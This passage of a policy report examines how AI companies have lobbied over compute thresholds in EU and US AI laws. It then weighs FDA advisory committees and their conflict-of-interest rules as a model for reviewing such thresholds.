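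One independently confirmed model would justify that step, since the burden on a harmless developer would be small. Extending the full duties would require results from many more of the models in the range, which the new disclosures would help provide. The lower threshold could expire after two annual reviews unless those results showed that other models below 10^26 had also reached the frontier.

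## Which changes AI companies ask for

AI companies rarely ask in public for a higher compute threshold. Microsoft did in June 2025, when it asked the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. That November, CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology firms, called the existing threshold "outdated" in its statement *Digital Omnibus* (2025). The developers of the most advanced models have mostly argued about other things, such as what the duties require and which government should impose them.

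### Who gains when a threshold moves

A company with models just above a threshold saves money if the threshold rises past them. Any extra risk is spread across the public, so each person's share is small. Political economists since Mancur Olson in the 1960s have therefore expected companies to organise better and argue harder than the people a rule protects.

If a threshold rises from *T* to *T′*, a company's gain is roughly:

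gain = *c* × (its own models between *T* and *T′*) − *r* × (rivals' models between *T* and *T′*)

Here *c* is the cost of the duties for one model, and *r* is the company's gain when a rival has to meet them for one model, for instance because the rival launches later.

Suppose that *c* is €3 million, *r* is €0.5 million, and five models lie between the two thresholds. A company that owns three of them gains €8 million from the change, while a leading developer that owns none loses €2.5 million. If the duties on those five models were worth €100 million to the EU's 450 million residents, each resident would lose about 22 cents. Few people would write to the Commission over that. (All the euro figures are invented.)

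Companies just above a threshold, or about to cross it, should therefore ask for a higher one. Companies well below it have little reason to spend money on the question, unless they fine-tune large models made by others. Companies far above it should be indifferent, or even welcome a lower threshold that also covers their competitors. This last prediction is the weakest, since most leading developers also sell smaller models that a lower threshold may cover.

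How much a developer benefits from a higher threshold also depends on how fast its training runs grow. If its largest runs have just reached 10^25 FLOP and grow four- to fivefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 exempts its newest models for about a year and a half. If the runs only double each year, the exemption lasts more than three years.

### Requests on the record

The table lists some of the main public requests. The positions are approximate because most of these companies don't publish their training compute.

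| Company or association | Date and forum | Position | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2024, letter on California's SB 1047 | Approaching 10^26 | Drop liability rules that would discourage open models |
| Anthropic | July and August 2024, letters on SB 1047 | Approaching 10^26 | Penalise actual harm instead of prescribing precautions; after amendments, qualified support |
| OpenAI | August 2024, letter on SB 1047 | Approaching 10^26 | Leave frontier AI to the federal government |
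| Elon Musk, head of xAI | August 2024, public post on SB 1047 | Approaching 10^26 | Pass the bill |
| Google and Meta | Early 2025, lobbying on the EU code of practice | Above 10^25 | Lighter duties |
| Microsoft | June 2025, paper sent to the German economy ministry | Probably approaching 10^25 | Raise the threshold to 10^26 and add an optional capability test |
| OpenAI | August 2025, letter to California's governor | Near 10^26 | Accept EU or federal commitments in place of state duties |
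| Anthropic | September 2025, endorsement of SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Accept 10^26 for now, though it may miss powerful models |
| CCIA Europe | November 2025, statement on the Digital Omnibus | Members above and below 10^25 | Raise the threshold |
| Mistral AI | Undated policy playbook | Just above 10^25 | "Define systemic-risk thresholds" |
| OpenAI | September 2026, public call | Almost certainly above 10^26 | Mandatory national rules |

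The 2024 entries fit the prediction badly. Four leading developers were approaching California's proposed threshold of 10^26, yet none of these requests was for a higher threshold. One reason may be that a higher threshold would have exempted their new models only briefly. The Legislature was also still deciding whether to pass a law, and a company that hopes to defeat a bill has little reason to negotiate its threshold. Musk's support is the hardest to explain by self-interest, since xAI's Grok-3 passed 10^26 within six months.

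### Raising the number

Microsoft's request appears in a three-page paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), an entry in the German register of lobbying, attributes the paper to Microsoft's German subsidiary and records that the economy ministry received it on 23 June 2025. Microsoft argued that 10^25 FLOP covered less capable models than legislators had intended, and wanted the new threshold in place before providers' duties began that August.

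Microsoft itself was probably close to the threshold. In August 2025 it announced its own large model, MAI-1-preview, and said it had trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in 19 days but take more than six months to reach 10^26. Microsoft did not publish the model's total training compute, but the change it wanted could well have exempted the model.

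Five weeks after Microsoft sent its paper, Bertuzzi reported that Germany was pressing for a higher threshold. The timing is only weak evidence that the paper influenced Germany, because France had asked for a review in January and German officials may have settled on their position before the paper arrived.

CCIA Europe's November statement mentioned the threshold in one sentence. Two months later, its *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made eight recommendations, none of them about compute. When negotiators agreed the final text in May, CCIA Europe (2026) complained that companies would still have to register AI systems that are not high-risk. The association's members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Uber, according to Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. A higher compute threshold would not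 help most of Uber's business, while later deadlines for high-risk systems could help nearly every member. The association may also have dropped the subject because the Commission wanted to keep the threshold out of the Omnibus.

Mistral, the French developer, should have the strongest interest in a higher EU threshold. LexisNexis (2025), citing Epoch AI, lists Mistral Large 2 among the models above the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate is only about twice that figure. In its policy playbook, Mistral asks the EU to define the thresholds for systemic risk but does not say, in that recommendation, whether they should rise. Mistral may not have needed to ask publicly for a higher threshold because the French government was already requesting one.

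Companies had also tried to shape the threshold before the AI Act was finalized. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites an interview with a researcher at a European think tank, who described attempts to raise the threshold and so narrow the definition of an advanced model. Other interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who co-founded Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

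### Changing what counts

A company can fall below an unchanged threshold if regulators change how they measure compute. Microsoft wanted them to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, arguing that developers rarely use all of such a dataset and cannot isolate the compute for the part they do use. Microsoft has an interest in this change because its Phi models learn largely from synthetic text. But Erben and colleagues gave the Commission similar advice about reusable synthetic data.

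Microsoft's capability test is more one-sided because it would be optional. A provider whose model used a lot of compute but performed poorly would choose the test to avoid the duties, while one whose model performed very well on little compute would avoid them by relying on the compute threshold. An optional test can therefore reduce the number of weak models the law covers, but it would not extend the law to capable, low-compute models like DeepSeek-R1. A compulsory test that could also bring models under the law would correct both errors.

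The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. After the industry objected, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this spending test with California's test of more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that spends $1 billion on training before it has any customers would have been a large developer under the first version but not under the final one. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the outcome, though both still wanted a federal law.

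In July 2025, by contrast, Anthropic proposed transparency rules for developers with around $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion a year in research and capital spending. That revenue threshold is a fifth of the one California adopted. Anthropic's warning that a 10^26 FLOP threshold might miss powerful models was also an argument for wider coverage. Both positions fit its stated concern about safety. Neither would have added to its own costs, so they also fit the prediction that a company above every proposed threshold will accept costs that fall on its smaller rivals.

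### Exempting some models or companies

Meta's main objection to SB 1047 was that a developer could not safely publish a model's parameters if it might be liable for what others did with them. An exemption for open models would have helped Meta far more than a higher threshold, because the exemption would have covered future models of any size.

The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties if they don't pose systemic risk, so developers benefit when their licences count as open source. Microsoft argued in its paper that the MIT and Apache licences qualify and that the licence for Meta's Llama 4 does not. Microsoft releases its Phi models under the MIT licence, so it would have kept the exemption while a competitor lost it. Microsoft was probably still right about the law, because Meta's licence requires very large companies to ask for permission, and the Commission's final guidelines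 exclude licences with such restrictions.

Another exemption concerned models derived from one that had already passed a safety assessment. A draft of the EU code let providers skip most of the safety work on a derived model if, among other conditions, it did not outscore the original on any leading benchmark of general ability. Microsoft wanted to require this only in "a majority of relevant categories", and suggested six categories. Under that rule, a derived model could meet the benchmark condition by matching the original in four categories, even if it was better at software engineering and acting autonomously, which are both useful for hacking.

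Associations disagree about exemptions based on company size. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, supported extending relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, which face many of the same difficulties in complying and raising money. CCIA Europe wanted to extend several of these concessions to every company, arguing that a provider's size is unrelated to how dangerous its system is. This argument is somewhat persuasive for high-risk systems, but extending a concession to every company makes it a general reduction in duties, which would benefit CCIA Europe's largest members most.

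California's SB 1047 shows how an exemption can outlast the reason for it. Its sponsor added the $100 million cost condition after start-ups worried that the bill would cover them as computing became cheaper. Only the Legislature could have changed that condition, so it would have limited every later revision of the compute threshold.

### Moving the decision to another government

OpenAI has asked for this most consistently. In 2024 it told the sponsor of SB 1047 that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. A year later, while California was considering SB 53, it urged Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under that arrangement the threshold would have mattered much less to OpenAI, which was going to sign the code and already had an agreement with one such agency, CAISI.

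A single national rule would save companies from applying several definitions to the same model. But Congress could also block state laws and then fail to agree on federal ones, which would remove state duties without replacing them. Leading the Future, a political fund, campaigns for national rules instead of state ones. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target.

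In September 2026 OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company that only wanted fewer duties would not have asked for compulsory ones, but OpenAI might still prefer a national law because it would also bind rivals or override state laws. The details of the proposal would show which reason mattered more, especially whether OpenAI would accept national duties while state laws stayed in force.

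### Access to officials

Industry has far more contact with officials than anyone else. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, citing campaigners' figures, said that 77% of the AI meetings senior Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry. In Washington, industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI that year. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, claimed that companies had used this access to keep most requirements for general-purpose models out of the draft AI Act.

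The sharpest dispute over access concerned the EU code of practice, which explains how providers can comply with the Act. Thirteen experts began drafting it in September 2024, with plenary sessions and workshops for around 1,000 participants (Euronews, 2025). *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports nearly 400 approved organisations.

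Companies that develop models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, and 15 American firms made up nearly half of the companies invited. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody sent them the minutes. In the larger meetings, only participants with a slot could speak. Participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

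Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Both complaints can be accurate, since the developers were few but had more direct access to the people writing the text.

The Commission did not answer the campaigners' questions before they published. It states on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that independent experts prepared the code "in a multi-stakeholder process". There is also a practical case for the workshops, since the drafters needed to know what the main developers could do, and a voluntary code would have achieved little if those developers had refused to sign. This justifies technical meetings with companies but not withholding the minutes. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati again accused the Commission, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), of giving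 a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move from the risks that providers must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change. This is stronger evidence of influence than the meetings are. The shared wording shows that the two companies coordinated, or at least copied from the same source, but not that the drafters acted because of them. The drafters could have settled that question by publishing their reasons.

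The consultants who helped run the process also had ties to the industry. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and Intellera belonged to a company that calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The think tank CEPS charged its corporate members, which included all three, €15,000 to €30,000 a year. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said that the consultants mainly organised meetings and contact with participants, but also summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have affected the draft without anyone outside noticing, though nobody has shown that this happened.

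Companies that signed the code now meet regularly with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, from OpenAI and Google to small European developers, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. These companies are on both sides of the 10^25 threshold, so they have no common interest in moving it. But the taskforce gives them regular private discussions of the rules, which academics and campaigners don't have.

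The Signatory Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Taskforce discussed a clause that may let a provider release a riskier model if competitors already sell comparable ones. Digital Magazin reported that the AI Office insisted providers could use the clause only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Providers' regular access to the Office evidently did not make it lenient on that point. The Office also published a report of the meeting within three weeks, which is better practice than was followed for the provider workshops.

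### What research on business influence has found

The best-known American study, by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), covered more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and nearly 1,700 public comments. It compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between its proposal and its final version. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence was greater when business sent a larger share of the comments. Businesses sent 57% of the comments, government bodies 19%, and other non-business groups and individuals 22%, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an American research group that favours stronger regulation.

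Yackee and Yackee studied mostly obscure rules, on subjects such as workplace safety and railways, with perhaps 50 comments each. Reviews of AI thresholds may attract similar numbers, since the draft of California's expert report drew just over 60 responses. The study measured whether rules moved towards what businesses wanted, not whether they became worse, and companies may have pointed out real mistakes.

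Later research suggests that much of the advantage comes from having better information. Dagonel, Judge-Lord and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 260,000 comments on the Dodd-Frank financial reforms and identified over 6,000 organisations that had lobbied on them. Wealthier organisations took part more often and had more success, apparently because they supplied better technical information rather than because they gave money to politicians. Regulated firms also sent most of the detailed comments on 90 EPA rules about toxic substances, as The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* recounts. AI companies hold most of the data on their own models, so their advantage could be even larger.

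Lobbying can still influence rules after the comment period ends. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* describes a study of the White House office that reviews draft federal rules. The study found that more lobbying at the office was associated with larger changes to the rules, and that the review process tended to favour business.

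For the EU threshold, the decision to start a revision matters most because the Commission has not formally begun one. This decision is harder to study because refusing to start leaves less evidence than changing a text, so researchers could easily miss a company that succeeds in delaying a review. Walters (2019) examined petitions that ask American agencies to make or change rules and concluded that they rarely transform policy.

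The Commerce Department never finished the reporting rule it proposed in September 2024, so there is no final text to compare with what companies asked for. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The proposal had already relaxed one threshold by raising the network speed that defines a reportable computing cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second.

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on AI policy. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, mainly with American researchers, think-tank staff and congressional aides, and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Interviewees named agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions governments consider) in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence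 over academics in 10, and control of information, such as withholding details about a model, in 9.

Most interviewees worried that industry would secure weak rules or none, though most did not think it had already captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hurt competitors, which is some evidence against the idea that leading developers mainly want to burden rivals. But the sample was small and partly drawn from the researchers' contacts, and the interviews took place before any of today's thresholds applied.

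Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they see AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. They searched news articles around major international AI events for known methods of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can show that companies use a method, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the method works, because a meeting that changed nothing seldom makes the news.

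### Telling capture from correction

A company's request to change a threshold is weak evidence that the threshold is wrong. Suppose a company just above the threshold would ask for a higher one 90% of the time if the threshold were too low, and 80% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the threshold was 50% likely to be too low should raise that estimate to only 53% after the request. If an independent expert would recommend a higher threshold 70% of the time when it was too low and 20% of the time when it was not, the expert's recommendation should raise the same 50% estimate to 78%. These percentages are invented, but a request is weak evidence whenever the company would make it whether or not the threshold was too low.

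Experts and policymakers had their own reasons to revisit the EU threshold. Yoshua Bengio and other experts backed a revision, though Bertuzzi's summary doesn't give the number they wanted, and Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26. Out-Law reported that early in 2025, EU policymakers also considered changing the threshold after the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the Commission now adopted 10^26, the number would match both Microsoft's request and a recommendation from experts whose reasoning is public.

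To prove capture, a critic would have to show that companies influenced a decision and that the decision served the law's purpose worse than the alternatives. Companies have asked the EU to raise its threshold, but it has not changed, so by that standard they have not captured it through those requests.

If the Commission does raise the threshold, the rest of its decision will reveal more about whose advice it followed than the new number will. Erben and colleagues proposed a higher threshold together with frequent reviews and individual designation of dangerous models below it. Microsoft, in its paper, asked for the higher threshold without either measure. The Commission would be following the experts if it adopted all three parts. If it raised the threshold but set no review date and left the AI Office without the staff to find dangerous models below it, it would be giving companies the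 part they wanted and would need to explain why.

Drafts and meeting records could settle some of the remaining questions, such as whether officials chose a number before or after companies proposed it, and whether they checked the companies' data. Evidence that a company had told officials its models below 10^26 were harmless, while its own unpublished tests showed otherwise, would be especially damaging. It would also matter if officials accepted benchmark results as grounds for raising a threshold but rejected equally good results as grounds for lowering one, because the rising number of covered models would not explain the difference.

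Companies can also make their advice more credible by supporting changes that would burden them. Anthropic's warning about models below 10^26 would be more credible if a lower threshold would newly cover one of its own models. A developer just below the threshold would be even more convincing if it published its test results and asked to be included.

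## FDA advisory committees, expert votes and conflicts of interest

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long relied on companies for evidence about their own products, and on outside experts who often have ties to those companies. FDA scientists reanalyse the companies' data, and committees of these experts vote on the results in public. Studies suggest that some financial ties make members more likely to back a company's drug, but rarely change the outcome. The choice of members may matter more than these ties. In July 2026, a committee that included several sellers and promoters of unapproved injections voted to ease restrictions on six such injections, against the advice of FDA staff.

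### From question to vote

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The two that review opioids each have 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers. Members serve for up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members with expertise in a particular meeting's topic.

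The FDA usually decides whether to hold a meeting, and it writes the questions. Its staff and the company seeking approval, called the sponsor, each prepare a briefing paper, which the FDA publishes beforehand. At the meeting, both sides present their case, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses the questions. Members vote simultaneously, so that they can't be swayed by each other's votes, and then explain their votes for the record. The FDA can disagree with the result.

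Advisory committee members may not confine themselves to the question the FDA asks, even when it is carefully worded. On 30 April 2026, a committee considered camizestrant, AstraZeneca's drug for a type of breast cancer. In the company's trial, patients switched to the drug as soon as tests detected a certain mutation, before scans showed the cancer growing. The FDA asked whether switching early had a clinically meaningful benefit, and the committee voted 6–3 that it did not. McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* reports that a former FDA official who attended said members had become fixated on the lack of a proven survival benefit. The FDA and AstraZeneca had both explained that the trial was not designed to prove one. The FDA approved the drug just over four months after the meeting, BioWorld reported.

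The committees can rely on unusually good evidence. A sponsor must submit full reports of its studies, including unfavourable ones, and normally the data for each patient. FDA statisticians can then redo the analysis, and inspectors can visit the trial sites. The law generally requires well-controlled trials, which compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not. The sponsor cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it, so withholding data only delays its own product.

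### The conflict-of-interest rules

Most voting members are special government employees, so a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, applies to them. It bars them from taking part in matters that could affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse, minor child or employer. Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form about their investments, contracts, grants and other ties. FDA staff rely on these answers without checking them against other sources.

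If staff find a conflict, the member cannot take part in the meeting unless the FDA grants a waiver. It can grant one if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict. At least 15 days before the meeting, the FDA must publish the type and size of the interest and its reasons for granting the waiver. These disclosures are more informative than the declarations of the EU's scientific panel, which do not give amounts. However, the FDA can also authorise a member to take part who has no disqualifying financial interest but might seem partial, for example because of a close relationship with someone at the company. It does not publish those authorisations.

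GAO counted 496 invitations to 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025. These led to 15 recusals, seven authorisations and one waiver, for a member with shares in two competing firms. The FDA's 17 other drug committees issued 2,566 invitations from June 2018 to the end of fiscal 2024, with 123 recusals and 51 waivers. About one invitation in 20 ended in recusal, which suggests that a committee can have strict rules and still keep most of its members. The rules probably exclude more people than this, since the FDA may never invite those with obvious conflicts. The cancer committee accounted for 57 of the 123 recusals and 24 of the 51 waivers. A committee on AI would probably also have many recusals and waivers, because companies employ or fund so many of the specialists.

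Outsiders still cannot tell how the FDA judges borderline conflicts of interest among advisory committee members. A 2012 law requires guidance on members' financial interests, but in 2019 the FDA withdrew guidance that set out a ten-step procedure, and it had not published a replacement by March 2026. The health department, which oversees the FDA, agreed with GAO's recommendation to set a timetable for the replacement.

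Another law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, requires committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints and generally to meet in public. A committee could be balanced without being independent if its members had opposing interests. The FDA's drug committees include a non-voting industry representative, whom the conflict rules do not cover. This person speaks openly for industry, so other members can take that into account when weighing the advice.

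Industry can also reach a committee through people who appear to speak for patients. Drug companies sometimes pay for members of the public to travel to meetings and testify, and speakers do not have to disclose this. Patient and consumer representatives on the committees can have less visible ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined nearly 240 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At almost 40%, at least one such representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped to fund, according to HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026). At one in ten drug reviews, the group's funders included the maker of the drug under review. An AI regulator that reserved committee seats for civil society would need to ask members about their organisations'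 funding as well as their own income.

### Whether financial ties change votes

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only 1% of members' appearances led to recusal. For 76 meetings with a clear vote on a product, the researchers recalculated the result without anyone who had any conflict. The vote became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, but the winning side never changed.

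People with any conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug, an effect too small to decide many votes. If members without ties have a 60% chance of supporting a drug, those with ties have a 66% chance, so four members with ties on a committee of 13 would add about a quarter of a vote on average. Many votes were also unanimous. Lurie worked at the time for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about conflicts. Evidence that conflicts changed outcomes would have helped the group's campaign, which makes the study's negative result more credible.

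However, the study had little power to detect the effect of ties to the sponsor itself, because only 11 meetings were suitable for that analysis. It also excluded a 2005 meeting about three painkillers, where advisers who had consulted for the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other advisers. Without those consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market.

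Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed much more data, covering 15,739 individual votes at 379 meetings over 15 years. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with no ties | Chance of support if an untied member's is 50% |
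|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 times (could be chance) | 54% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 83% |

The last column is calculated from her odds ratios. One likely reason for the pattern is that ties to competitors offset ties to the sponsor, since approval of one company's drug can hurt the others. But companies may also recruit people who already think well of their drugs, in which case the payment did not cause the vote. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper, raises the possibility that people with industry ties tend to have more expertise, so excluding them could make a committee both less biased and less competent.

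Ties to several companies don't guarantee balance on an AI threshold, because the companies may all benefit from the same change. For example, a committee member who consults for three developers with models just above 10^25 FLOP has three reasons to favour a higher threshold. A regulator would have to ask how a change would affect each company and whether those effects offset one another.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

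Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed all 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's eventual action matched the committee's recommendation in 262 (88%) of the 298 votes the researchers could compare. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported. It also approved a third of those the committees opposed, often years later, when new evidence may have been available. The median time to approval for those drugs was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a favourable vote.

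Close agreement does not prove that the committees persuaded the FDA. As Daval and colleagues point out, advisers may have predicted what the agency would do anyway, or the agency may have organised the committee to get the answer it wanted. The FDA can also avoid a vote by not holding a meeting. Meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, while the rate of agreement stayed fairly steady.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

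In April 2025, under Commissioner Martin Makary, the FDA said it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official members of its advisory committees wherever the law allowed, with rare exceptions when expertise was scarce. Companies could still present their views at meetings. One commentator in BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* noted that industry representatives had no vote and little ability to influence the outcome.

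The FDA then nearly stopped holding meetings on individual drugs. A senior official said in September 2025 that they were unnecessary and took too much work, and the FDA held none between July 2025 and the camizestrant meeting. According to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings in 2025 and three decisions that went against the vote. From 2020 to 2024, the FDA went against 16% of votes. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so seven meetings are too few to show a change of policy.

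The FDA had meanwhile begun publishing its letters rejecting drugs. In KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, objected that the FDA writes these letters to explain decisions it has already made, whereas it holds advisory committee meetings to get advice before deciding. The FDA also held five "expert panels" in 2025, which it treats as exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including the act's requirement for balanced membership.

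The dispute over peptides was a harder test of the conflict rules. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and wellness clinics sell some as unapproved injections for healing injuries or looking younger. The FDA asked its Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee whether pharmacies should be allowed to prepare seven of them. Earlier committees, made up mostly of academics, had rejected a series of peptides. The new one included more than half a dozen people who ran clinics, online businesses or pharmacies specialising in peptides, according to the Associated Press' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who oversees the FDA, has said he uses peptides and wants to relax the restrictions.

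FDA staff advised against all seven peptides, but the committee supported six (Howard, 2026, *The future of peptides in the US is about to become clearer*). Three of the six passed by 8–6, and those votes would have been evenly split if two of the eight supporters had not voted. Members' ties to the industry could therefore have decided the result, unlike in Lurie's 76 meetings, but this depends on which members voted for the peptides.

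A health department spokesperson said that members went through the same ethics review as all other FDA advisers, according to HealthDay's *FDA Scientists Warn Against Expanded Peptide Access As Kennedy Reshapes Advisory Panel* (2026). Lurie replied that a reputable panel would normally exclude people with a financial interest in the vote. FDA staff had also raised concerns internally before the meeting, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported. The vote went ahead, but because the staff's briefing papers were published, anyone could see that the committee had departed from the agency's own reading of the evidence.

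On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national drive to recruit committee members and invited people to nominate themselves. The drive could widen the pool, but the health secretary and the FDA commissioner can also appoint members directly. The post of commissioner has been unstable, and Sara Brenner was the latest person to take it on an acting basis, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

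### A committee for an AI threshold

The table shows how the main parts of the FDA's procedure might apply if a regulator wanted a committee of this kind to advise on raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

| | Drug approval | AI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case | The drug's manufacturer | The regulator, or a company asking for the change |
| Who submits data | The manufacturer | Every developer with a model between the two thresholds, and the leading developers for comparison |
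| What they submit | Full trial reports and patient data | Training compute, and results for each test task |
| Who checks it | FDA staff | Government testers or independent evaluators |
| What the committee votes on | Whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks | How many of the models have high-impact capabilities |

A company that asked for a higher threshold could not be the sole sponsor, because it has no data on its rivals' models. The regulator would have to collect the data and would probably also draft the proposal. The FDA's procedure works partly because the people who reanalyse the data are not the ones who want approval, so the regulator should then have someone else check the evidence.

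Developers would need to submit results for versions of their models without safeguards, including results they chose not to publish. They should also provide the raw record of each test, so that the checkers could tell when a model failed only because its developer set up the test badly. The checkers could repeat a random sample of the tests.

The committee could vote on whether at least nine in ten models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lack high-impact capabilities, and separately on whether the regulator can find the exceptions quickly enough. If members answered yes to the first question and no to the second, the regulator would know that it needed more staff before raising the threshold to 10^26. The committee should not vote on the threshold itself, because that also means weighing missed models against wrongly covered ones, and politicians should make that judgment.

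### Where the comparison fails

A drug committee considers one product with a fixed composition and a stated use, while an AI threshold applies to a class of models, including some that nobody has built yet. Test results for today's models can therefore soon become a poor guide to the models it covers.

AI also has no equivalent of the controlled trial for this question. Researchers can measure how much a model helps with a task by randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without it, but they cannot randomly assign legal duties to models and compare the resulting disasters, because serious disasters are too rare and a released model can affect everyone. The committee would have to infer risk from capability tests, and members who accepted every test result could still reasonably disagree about that inference.

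Conflict rules are also harder to apply to a class of products. In Lurie and colleagues' study, 34% of appearances by members and voting consultants at general meetings involved a disclosed conflict, compared with 23% at meetings about a specific product. The transcripts lacked details for 60% of the conflicts at general meetings and 14% of those at product-specific meetings. Federal ethics regulations exempt advisory committee members from the ban if their conflict comes from their job and the matter affects their employer only as part of a class. An employee of an AI company might therefore be able to vote on a threshold without a waiver, but the exemption does not cover shares, which many of these employees own.

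A drug company must produce evidence to sell its product, but AI developers have no such reason to supply evidence for a lower threshold. A legislature could give the regulator power to demand that evidence, or make the threshold fall automatically unless developers showed that it should not.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Proposals to copy the FDA usually call for much more than an advisory committee. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt called for a federal agency that could keep dangerous algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. The agency would also sort algorithms into regulatory classes by design, complexity and potential for harm, which is close to setting a threshold. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on the FDA's example to propose ways of overseeing the large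 general models on which other products are built.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs, and Carson Ezell warned in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying the FDA's approval process would suit frontier AI badly. The regulated product is hard to define when developers keep modifying a model and other companies build on it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the possible harms, which may spread far beyond the people who chose to use the model. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better testing and experience with lighter regulation could make approval more workable later.

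Another objection is that approval would favour large companies, which can more easily afford long tests and delays. Compulsory approval would also go much further than the duties attached to any present threshold.

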